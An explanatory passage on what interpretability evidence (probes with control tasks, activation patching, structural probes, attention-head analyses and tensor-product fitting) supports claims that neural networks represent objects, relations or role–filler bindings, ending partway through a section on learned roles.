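# What Interpretability Evidence Supports Saying That a Neural Network Represents Objects, Relations or Tuples

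## What it means to say a network represents an object, a relation or a tuple

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. People design the layers and the training procedure. Training sets the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, but doesn't produce a description of how the network does its task. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to supply that description. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the part that examines a network's internal computations as well as its behaviour mechanistic interpretability.

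Many results in this field take the form "the network represents X", where X may be a person in a story or the colour of a disc on a game board. These claims vary in how much structure they attribute to the network. A network that has processed the text "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" (from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's *Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025, with the clauses swapped) may contain numbers from which a researcher can tell that Ann was mentioned. It is a much stronger claim that the network represents Ann as one thing among others, or the relation of loving, or the tuple (Ann, loves, pie), which is an ordered list in which each place has its own meaning. Here, a structural claim is a claim that a network represents an object, a relation or a tuple, and not merely that it carries information about one.

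### Activations and the residual stream

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called an activation. In a language model, an activation typically has thousands of entries and can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular mix of entries that change together. A subspace is a small set of directions, which a researcher can read or change without changing the rest.

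Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out the normalisation steps,

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. The vector at any layer is therefore the token's initial vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far.

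In a model that generates text from left to right, attention lets a token draw information only from the tokens before it. The vector at "Ann" in "Ann loves pie" therefore cannot contain anything about the pie, and a researcher looking for a trace of Ann's favourite food has to search at "pie" or a later token.

### Probes and their controls

The simplest way to find out what an activation contains is to train a probe on it. A researcher runs the network on many texts for which the relevant fact is known, such as which food Ann loves, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the fact from the saved vector and tests it on texts not used in training. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the vector's entries, while more powerful probes are themselves small neural networks.

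Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough examples. A high score may then reflect what the probe learned, while the network contributes little more than the identity of the words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps the vector for "walk" to the label "verb" because it has memorised that pair.

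A control shows what score a method reaches when the structure of interest is absent. Hewitt and Liang built theirs by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, the same one wherever the word occurs, so a probe could score well only by memorising the labels. They called the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task selectivity. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real labels, at 97.3%, but it reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

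Their other task bears more directly on structure because it concerns a relation. For each word, the probe had to pick out the word in the sentence on which it depends grammatically. The control assigned each word one of three arbitrary rules (attach to yourself, to the first word, or to the last word). The one-hidden-layer probe got 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the arbitrary rules, so the 92.3% alone is not good evidence that the network represents grammatical relations.

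*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe's accuracy on a control task with random labels fell substantially when the network was untrained. The control score therefore depends partly on the activations and cannot measure the probe alone, so an untrained network with the same architecture is worth running as a second control.

Even a probe that passes every control doesn't establish that the network represents the information the probe decodes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word because nothing in the pond uses it.

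### Interchange interventions

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations and observing the output. The most common method is the interchange intervention, or activation patching, which overwrites part of the activations in one run with those from a run on another input. The procedure below follows *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), with Ann and Pete as the example.

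1. Choose two texts that differ in one respect. The base is "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. What does Ann love?" and the source is "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie. What does Ann love?"
2. Choose what to replace, for instance the residual stream at the last token after a middle layer.
3. Run the network on the source and save that vector.
4. Run it on the base, putting the saved vector in place of the original one.
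5. Compare the probabilities of "pie" and "jam" with those in the unaltered base run.
6. Repeat for other layers and positions.

Suppose the answer flips from "pie" to "jam". The vector clearly affects the answer, but it might hold the pairing of Ann with jam, or it might hold only the finished answer "jam" and nothing about Ann. A different source text can separate some of the possibilities. Suppose we patch the last-token vector from "Tom loves ale, Sue loves tea. What does Sue love?" into the base. A vector that holds the finished answer should make the network output "tea". A vector that holds only something like "the second clause" should produce "jam", because jam is in the second clause of the base. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger design their experiments this way, with longer lists, so that each account of the mechanism predicts a different word.

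A patch can only reveal parts of the network that respond to the difference between the two texts. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, the direction of the patch matters too. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the clean one. If the network stores Ann's food in two places and either is enough for the behaviour, corrupting one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that place. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input can also lead to different interpretability results.

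A successful edit also doesn't prove that the researcher's description of it is right. Barez and colleagues warn that adding a vector to the activations may shift several features at once, or produce the desired output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. The usual precaution is again a control, an edit of the same size in a random direction. A formal theory called causal abstraction addresses how much a match between a network and a simple algorithm proves, but researchers disagree about the answer.

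### Claims of rising strength

The weakest claim about the example is that the network carries information about Ann. A probe can show this by distinguishing texts that mention Ann from texts that don't. Since the name is in the input, it would be surprising if the probe failed.

Next comes the claim that the network ties Ann to pie. Whatever marks that certain items belong together goes by the name of binding, and a list of ingredients does not contain it. A small calculation shows why. Give each name and each food a vector of two numbers:

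Ann = (1, 0), Pete = (0, 1), pie = (1, 0), jam = (0, 1).

Keep names and foods in separate places and add up each kind. For "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" the names come to (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and the foods come to (1, 1) as well. For the swapped text, "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie", the names are the same and the foods are the same, so the totals are (1, 1) and (1, 1) again. Adding pair by pair does not help. The true pairs give (2, 0) and (0, 2), the swapped pairs give (1, 1) and (1, 1), and both sets add up to (2, 2). No probe of any power can recover from these totals who loves what, because it receives identical numbers in the two cases. A probe for the presence of Ann, or of pie, would meanwhile score perfectly. (Multiplying names with foods before adding, as in a tensor product, is one way to keep the pairing.)

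A real network can keep word order, so consider a state that does. Let a be 1 if Ann is the first name and 0 if Pete is, and let b be 1 if pie is the first food and 0 if jam is. Ann loves pie exactly when a and b are equal. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and classifies the state as "Ann loves pie" when the result is above zero. The results for the two cases where Ann loves pie, (1, 1) and (0, 0), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The results for the two cases where she loves jam, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to the same amount. The results therefore cannot be above zero in both pie cases and below zero in both jam cases.

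So if a linear probe can read the pairing from an activation, whichever clause comes first, the network must already have combined the names with the foods. A more powerful probe could combine them itself, so its success would be weaker evidence that the network had done so.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger write such a text as a matrix with one row per clause, here (Ann, pie) above (Pete, jam). Exchanging the rows gives "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", which reports the same facts, while exchanging only the foods gives "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie", which reports different ones. If a state represents the facts, something in it should stay the same after the first exchange and change after the second. A state that changes after both may encode only word order.

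A still stronger claim is that the network distinguishes who loves from what is loved. A role is a slot in a structure, such as the one who loves, and a filler is the item that occupies it. "Ann loves pie" is a poor test of roles because only Ann could be the one who loves. A network could tell the two items apart by the kind of word each is, without representing roles. The test needs fillers that can occupy either role, as in "Ann loves Pete" and "Pete loves Ann", where the same two people appear in swapped roles.

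A further claim is that the slots are reusable, meaning that they accept fillers that have not appeared in them before. The alternative is a table with a separate entry for each combination. With 100 names and 100 foods, the table needs 10,000 entries, while a scheme with slots needs 200 items and a way to combine them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference with the old example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so does not contain the answer to 13 × 12. Researchers can test for reusable slots by fitting a probe or an intervention on some names and foods and trying it on others. A test that uses only new combinations of familiar items is easier to pass, so passing it is weaker evidence.

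The last claim is that the network keeps track of one individual through change. Ann may stop loving pie and start loving jam, and she is still Ann. A text may also contain two women called Ann, one of whom loves pie, or refer to a single Ann by name and then as "Pete's sister". A direction in activation space that responds only to the name would not distinguish the two women, and would not respond to "Pete's sister". To keep track of an individual, the network needs something that stays the same for her when her name or attributes change, and that differs for everyone else.

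The order of these claims is only rough. A vision network might track a ball behind a screen yet have no slots for relations. A language model might fill slots without error within a sentence but lose track of the person by the next paragraph.

### Harding's three criteria

This still leaves open when an activation counts as a representation. Machine learning researchers often use the word for any intermediate activation, and in that sense networks trivially have representations. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the narrower sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, where a representation helps to explain why a system succeeds or fails. Harding takes three conditions that philosophers widely endorse and specifies what each would require in an experiment. The property in question, Z, is a finite set of labels, such as noun, verb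 and the other parts of speech.

The activations must carry information about the label Z. The amount is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. A probe's average loss sets an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so a probe that predicts the labels well on new inputs guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information. The test is to find such a probe.

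Harding's **use** condition requires that the system use the information to perform its task. The test is to edit the activation so that the label is harder to read from it but everything else stays the same, which Harding calls "ablate". If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. Nobody knows how the later layers read an activation, so Harding uses probes as a substitute for them. The edit must make every plausible probe for Z less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, an edit meant to obscure whether a noun is singular might disrupt the network's analysis of the whole sentence, and the drop in performance would not show that the network uses number. Harding grants that experiments can only approximate this test, by training several probes and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size, and accepts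 that representation becomes a matter of degree.

**Misrepresentation.** An activation represents Z only if it can also misrepresent Z. In Harding's example, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher makes a "correct" edit, changing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun while its other properties stay the same. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

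Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a reversed version of the third test, in which researchers patch in information from an input that has the property and check whether the network predictably mistakes the present input for one that has it too. This is close to an interchange intervention and much easier to carry out. Harding has reservations about relying on it because it presupposes that the network represented the other input correctly.

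Yetman keeps the first two conditions in a modified form and drops the third. His counterexample is a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. He also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task, when a map ought to help with any journey in the city. The second objection seems more useful for structural claims. If editing a state changes the answer to "What does Ann love?" as predicted but not the answer to "Who loves pie?", the state looks more like a cue for one question than a record of a fact about Ann.

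The criteria settle whether a network represents something, but not whether what it represents has the form of an object, a relation or a tuple. Suppose Z has just two labels, "Ann–pie and Pete–jam" and "Ann–jam and Pete–pie", and a network has a single direction that is positive for one label and negative for the other. A probe can easily decode the label from this direction, erasing it makes the answers worse, and reversing its sign corrects a wrong answer, so the network meets all three criteria. Yet no part of the direction stands for Ann or for pie, and the direction would be useless for a text about Zoe and quinces. Harding's framework is about properties, so this is not an objection to it. Yetman allows a state to represent objects and propositions as well, but his conditions do not tell them apart either.

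Part of the difficulty is that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from well-known papers in which the word means something inside the network in one sentence and something in the world in the next. Philosophers separate the vehicle, which is the activation or direction that represents, from the content, which is what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the content could be an object, a property, a relation or an entire proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They write that it is an open question whether and how models build representations of propositions out of smaller ones. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against expecting one answer, since a single network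 may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. There is also a dispute, drawing on the philosophers W. V. Quine and David Chalmers, about whether these objects and relations are the network's or the researcher's.

A structural claim therefore needs evidence on more points than Harding's three. These are the questions to put to each case:

1. Is the item decodable beyond controls, such as random labels, an untrained network or the bare identity of the words?
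2. Does changing the activation change behaviour in the way the claim predicts, and do random changes of the same size fail to do so?
3. Do swapped pairings of the same items produce different states?
4. Do order and role matter where they should, and does the scheme still work with new fillers?
5. Does the network keep an individual distinct from others like it, and follow it over time as its attributes change?

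## Syntax trees and who did what to whom

Grammar was an early test case for structural claims because linguists already had a notation for the relations in a sentence. In a dependency tree, every word except the root is attached to the word it depends on grammatically. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is attached to "was" because the chef is the one out of food, even though the sentence contains the words "the store was out of food" in a row.

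### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether such trees are present in the vectors of ELMo and BERT, two language models that had never received trees in training. Their probe is a matrix B that multiplies every word's vector. The hypothesis is that a single B works for all sentences, so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors is close to the number of edges between the two words in the tree:

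d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j)) ≈ d_T(w_i, w_j)

They fitted B to a corpus that people had parsed by hand, minimising the gap between the two sides:

min_B Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

where s runs over the sentences and |s| is the number of words in a sentence.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, uses the chef sentence as its example. "Chef" is one edge from "was". "Store" is four edges away (store, to, went, chef, was), although it stands right next to "was" in the text. To see how vectors could hold this, put "was" at zero and give each edge a direction of its own:

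was = (0, 0, 0, 0), chef = (1, 0, 0, 0), went = (1, 1, 0, 0), to = (1, 1, 1, 0), store = (1, 1, 1, 1).

The squared distance from "store" to "was" is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and from "chef" to "was" it is 1, which match the distances in the tree. The ordinary distance from "store" to "was" is only 2, which may be why squared distances worked better in practice. The squared length of each vector is also the word's depth below the root. Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to predict depth, since the deeper of two words joined in the tree depends on the other.

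They scored the distance probe by joining the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counting the correct edges, ignoring direction. They scored the depth probe on whether it identified the root.

| Vectors given to the probe | Correct edges | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word joined to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
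| The same vectors after an untrained network layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The 26.8% is good evidence that the probe did not simply learn to parse, since a probe trained the same way on the words alone failed. The untrained layer is a harder baseline because it mixes each word with its neighbours without having learned anything about English, but BERT still beats it by about 23 points. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, but the trees need far fewer dimensions, since a B with 64 to 128 output dimensions did as well as a larger one.

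Even a perfect structural probe would recover only which words belong together and which governs which, not which name is the subject and which the object, because the edges in its trees have no labels. In both "Ann loves Pete" and "Pete loves Ann", each name is one edge from "loves" and two edges from the other name, and each word has the same depth. The probe would therefore return identical numbers for the two sentences.

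### Control tasks and the question of use

Hewitt and Liang use control tasks to address another objection, that a probe may do well by remembering words. Of the probes they tested, the closest to the structural probe was a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words as h_iᵀ A h_j for some matrix A. In finding the word on which each word depends, it reached 89.0% accuracy on real grammar and 82.4% on arbitrary rules. The difference, called selectivity, is 6.6 points, which is better than the one-hidden-layer probe's −0.7, but not by a large margin.

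Selectivity can also change how we judge a layer. A linear probe for parts of speech was much more selective on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network (31.4 versus 20.6), though its accuracy was nearly the same (96.6% versus 96.3%). Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing to the second layer. Hewitt and Liang attribute the higher selectivity to word identity being harder to read from that layer, so a probe that does well there has to use other information.

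The control tests for only one way a probe can score well without the network representing syntax. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing one label per word removes the ambiguity that makes real grammar difficult. A lookup table with no learned parameters can then solve the task optimally by returning the label each word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Performance on the task is therefore weak evidence of whether a probe could work out grammar from context by itself. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probes in their 2026 survey.

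Selectivity also doesn't show whether the model uses the tree, because both scores would be the same if every later layer ignored it. Testing for use requires an intervention. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) altered BERT's vectors until a probe read a different tree from them, then ran the rest of the model on the altered vectors. In some BERT-based models, the predictions changed in a way that suggests the model uses something like tree distance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) instead erased grammatical properties from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it hurt the model's performance. These interventions provide some evidence that networks use syntax of this kind, and a high probe score is a poor substitute for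 that evidence.

### Similarity between sentences

Identifying a sentence's subject and object is not enough to tell who did what to whom. In "The lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent, the one who acts, and the author is the patient, the one acted on. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the author is now the subject, but the lawyer is still the agent. Linguists call agent and patient thematic roles, and either person could fill either role in these sentences.

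Denning, Guo and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, 2025) studied four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They wrote 94 base sentences like the one about the lawyer and compared each with its passive version, which keeps the roles, and with a swapped version, "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. For each sentence they took one vector, at the full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They compared sentences by measuring the angle between their vectors.

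In all four models, the swapped sentence was closer to the base than the passive one. The effect was strongest in BERT, where it appeared in an estimated 95% to 100% of sentence sets, and weakest in Llama 2, at 77% to 91%. But when 120 people rated the same kinds of pairs for similarity, they judged the passive closer to the base.

This shows that syntax and word order affect the vector as a whole more than roles do, but not that the roles are missing. The passive adds "was" and "by" and moves both nouns, and a measure that uses every entry of the vector will include the effects of all these changes. Roles might occupy only a few entries, as some grammatical properties seem to. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, searched multilingual BERT for the entries most informative about each of 29 combinations of language and grammatical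 property, and found that the best entries for number and gender overlapped strongly across languages.

A comparison with brain activity has the same strength and weakness. Researchers at the University of Melbourne scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences, many of which used the same words in swapped roles. They then measured how closely the similarities between sentences in each model matched those in brain activity. For pairs with shared vocabulary, the average correlation in the brain's language areas was −0.045 for transformers, 0.047 for graphs that explicitly represent the relations between words, and 0.070 for a hybrid that keeps a separate vector for each role.

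The models with explicit relations did better, but these correlations are tiny, and the order changed when the models were compared with people's own similarity ratings. On that comparison the transformers reached 0.639, behind the hybrid at 0.698 but ahead of the graphs at 0.533. The hybrid also got its roles from GPT-4, itself a transformer, which labeled each part of the sentence as agent, patient and so on. A transformer can evidently output roles well enough to build a better model of sentence meaning, even if the similarity between transformers' sentence vectors gives those roles too little weight.

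### Looking in other parts of the network

Denning and colleagues then searched for roles in smaller parts of the network. A classifier might succeed on their first sentences by, for example, checking for "by" and the order of the nouns, so they wrote harder ones. Each of 50 sets expressed an event and its reversal in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentences' vectors, whether the man and the woman had the same roles in both. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, in all 66 possible splits.

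Most accuracies were below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the split, and was near or below chance on more than a third of the splits. A general code for agent and patient should produce accuracy consistently above chance.

However, the test could give low scores even to a network with a clean linear code for roles, depending on how the sentence pairs are ordered. Suppose a network had a perfect role direction, with +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if the roles match, and +2 or −2 if they don't. A linear classifier makes a single cut along this line, so it cannot separate 0 from both +2 and −2. If the sentence in which the man gives always comes first in a mismatched pair, only +2 occurs, and the classifier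 can separate it from 0.

The result was quite different for attention heads. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and it computes weights that set how much each token draws from every other token. Denning and colleagues gave a linear classifier the weights between the verb and the nouns in two sentences. They could do this only in BERT because the method needs attention in both directions. Several of BERT's 144 heads did well, and the best, head 5 in layer 11, reached 79% accuracy on constructions the classifier had not seen. Its accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 78.4% as the two sentences became more different in syntax.

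In this head, the verb's attention weight was higher on the agent than on the patient in most constructions, whether the agent was the grammatical subject or came at the end after "by". The study held out constructions but not nouns, so it doesn't show whether the pattern extends to new nouns.

"BERT represents who did what to whom" is therefore too vague to be true or false. The overall geometry of BERT's sentence vectors mostly follows syntax, and a linear classifier can recover little about roles from them, but the attention weights of head 5 in layer 11 separate agent from patient fairly reliably. A claim about a relation has to name both the part of the network and the measure. From the sentence vectors alone, it would have been natural to conclude that BERT lacks the relation altogether.

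This study didn't change any head's weights and check the effect on the output, so by Harding's criteria it is still open whether the network uses the information a head attends to. This can't be assumed, because in earlier work on BERT that Denning and colleagues cite, many heads attended to the same information, and disabling some of them even improved performance.

### Semantic role circuits

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, do look at causes. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. Their prompts come in pairs. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a destination like "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" calls for an instrument like "truck". They covered eight roles, including location, time and beneficiary,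 in three Pythia models (14 million to 1 billion parameters) and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. They kept only pairs on which the model got both words right.

Patching every connection separately would be expensive, so they estimated the effects. The score of a connection from component u to component v is

S(u→v) = Δ_uᵀ ḡ_v

where Δ_u is the difference in u's activation between the two prompts. The other term, ḡ_v, is the average rate at which the loss (the negative log-probability of the right word) changes as the input to v changes, taken at five points between the prompts. The 200 connections with the largest scores make up the circuit.

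The main result is that 20 components account for 89–92% of the total score in Pythia-1B. That total covers only the 31–36 components left in the circuit, and 20 of them would account for 56–65% even if all mattered equally, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

The better evidence comes from running the circuit alone and measuring how much of the full model's performance it keeps, on a scale from 0 (no circuit) to 1 (the whole network). To check whether the circuits depend on one preposition, Aljaafari and colleagues replaced "with the" with phrases such as "using the", and "in the" with phrases such as "near the". The circuits scored 0.66 for instruments and 0.73 for locations, close to their scores on the original prompts. So a small part of the network is enough for much of the task, but not all of it. The beneficiary circuit never passed the threshold for being indispensable,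 which the paper defines in more than one way.

It is more doubtful whether the task requires roles. The right answers for instruments come from a list of tools, and those for locations from a list of places. A network would pass if it had learned that tools tend to follow "with the" and "using the", even if it didn't connect the tool to the courier or the delivery. In one of the paper's examples, "The driver sent the wall about the" should be continued with "plan", and the words before "about the" are very unlikely to help. Two attention heads, in layers 12 and 14, appear in seven of the eight circuits, which fits this reading. They may do something general, such as choosing a noun that suits the preceding phrase.

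The prompts also never swap agent and patient. The courier always delivers and the package is always delivered, so the same circuits could exist in a network that could not distinguish "Ann loves Pete" from "Pete loves Ann".

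## Testing whether a network stores fillers in roles

Testing for roles is easier with a specific proposal about how a vector could hold them. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) makes one that researchers have since looked for in trained networks.

### Tensor products

In Smolensky's scheme, every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each entry of f by each entry of r. The resulting grid of numbers is their tensor product, f ⊗ r. A structure with several bindings is the sum of their products:

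T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

This solves the problem with Ann and Pete, where adding up plain vectors gave the same total for the true and swapped pairings. Let each food fill a role that belongs to a person, such as "what Ann loves". Ann's role is (1, 0), Pete's is (0, 1), pie is (1, 0) and jam is (0, 1). With rows for the food's entries and columns for the role's entries, the sums are

Ann–pie and Pete–jam: [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

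Ann–jam and Pete–pie: [[0, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 0]] = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The two matrices differ, and mentioning Pete first changes neither of them, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

Multiplying the first matrix by the vector for Ann's role gives (1, 0), which is pie, and multiplying the second gives (0, 1), which is jam. This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. If Pete's role were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matrix for the true pairing by Ann's role would give pie plus 0.6 of jam. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is still possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. To recover Ann's filler here, we multiply by (1, −0.75) instead, because its dot product is 1 with Ann's role and 0 with Pete's.

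A bad choice of roles loses the pairing again. If the roles are "the one who loves" and "what is loved", adding up the bindings from both clauses gives the same result whether Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam or Ann loves jam and Pete loves pie. Smolensky gives a similar example with letters, where the roles are first and second position, and the pairs ab and cd together produce the same bindings as ad and cb. More specific roles, such as "comes just before b", avoid this. Another option is to multiply three vectors, one for each place in (Ann, loves, pie), and add up these products. This takes a lot of space, because the product of three vectors with 1,000 entries each has a billion entries.

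### Whether the parts do causal work

Smolensky began this work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), who argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought requires representations with real parts that help cause behaviour. They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the machine responds to that structure. The other machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". It makes the same inference, but no part of the "A and B" node stands for A, and changing the labels would not affect how the machine runs.

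Fodor and Pylyshyn also saw that a set of features labelled with roles can fail to specify which fillers belong to which relation. If a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by a set of features such as John-agent, loves and Mary-patient, the set doesn't determine whether Mary is loved or hated. Adding a feature for every combination, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would require roughly as many features as there are sentences. They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic computer, but in their view the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware.

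Smolensky's scheme builds combinations from reusable vectors, so it doesn't need a new feature for each combination. He also rejected the idea that networks should merely run symbolic programs. He thought that symbolic structures usefully describe a network's information, but that the processing is parallel and continuous. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, the central claim of such replies is that a network can have a combinatorial syntax, and processes sensitive to it, without being a classical symbol system.

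Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected the solution. Critics on his side objected that a tensor product does not contain its constituents in the way that a sentence contains words. The objection has some force, because the same matrix can be decomposed in different ways. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] is the sum of Ann–pie and Pete–jam, but it is also half the product of (1, 1) with itself plus half the product of (1, −1) with itself. The four numbers alone give no reason to prefer either decomposition, but the way the rest of the network uses them could. Part of the dispute can therefore be tested by experiment. If changing only the Ann–pie term changes the answer about Ann but not the answer about Pete, that is evidence for the first decomposition.

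### Fitting tensor products to a trained network

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, looked for this structure in recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector as they go. In their main experiments, one network, the encoder, compressed up to six digits into a vector of 60 numbers, and a second network, the decoder, had to reproduce the digits from it. Nothing in the design told the networks to use roles. The test went as follows:

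1. Train the encoder and decoder together.
2. Choose a set of roles, such as position counted from the left.
3. Learn a vector for each digit and each role, and a linear map, so that the mapped sum of tensor products comes close to the encoder's vector.
4. Give this approximation to the original decoder, with no further training, and count how often the output is right.

They call the result substitution accuracy. It is more informative than the distance between the vectors, because a small error may matter a lot to the decoder or not at all. For encoders and decoders that work from left to right, the results depended on the task:

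| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Position from both ends | Same role for every digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the digits | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse them | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort them | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The copying result is strong evidence that the network encodes a sequence as a sum of digit–position bindings. A lookup table for whole sequences couldn't produce this result, because only 210 possible bindings (ten digits times 21 possible pairs of positions, counted from the two ends) have to account for tens of thousands of sequences. Most other schemes failed on the same task, which shows that the method cannot fit just any structure to the vectors.

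Sorting needs only how many times each digit occurs, and the last column, which ignores order, does almost as well as the others. A network will apparently drop positions when its task doesn't need them. No scheme fitted well, however, when the encoder and decoder were both bidirectional. That network copied only 83% of sequences correctly, and McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether it used roles they hadn't tried, some other kind of structure, or no robust structure.

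They then tested four networks that turn real sentences into vectors, trained on tasks such as rating film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In most tests, a "bag of words", which gives every word the same role, approximated the vectors nearly as well as the structured schemes did. The clearest exception was the test of whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, an encoder that builds its vector along a parse tree, a classifier made the same judgment from the approximation as from the original vector in 76% of cases when the roles were tree positions, compared with 58% for a bag of words.

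Tests with analogies also found some structure. If words fill positions counted from the left, subtracting the vector for "I see" from the one for "I see now" should give the same result as subtracting "you know" from "you know now". If positions are counted from the right, the results should differ, because adding "now" shifts the position of every other word by one. Across sets of such analogies, the encoders behaved more as if they used positions or trees than a bag of words. McCoy and colleagues' best guess was that the encoders used a bag of words plus some incomplete structural information, though an untested scheme might have fit better.

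Even 99% substitution accuracy shows equivalence only on the inputs tested. The roles were fitted for at most six digits, so the method has no role vector for a seventh and makes no prediction for it. Because the method replaces the whole vector at once, it doesn't show that the decoder treats each binding as a separate part.

### Learned roles and replaced constituents

Choosing roles by hand limits the method to structures that researchers think of. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to assign roles from a set of 50. They applied it to a recurrent network that turned commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump, and got 98.47% of test commands right.

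The best hand-made scheme, which defined a word's role by its two neighbours, had a substitution accuracy of only 44%, compared with 94.83% for learned roles. The learned scheme could blend several roles for one word, but accuracy was still 92.44% when Soulos and colleagues allowed exactly one role per word and refitted the vectors.

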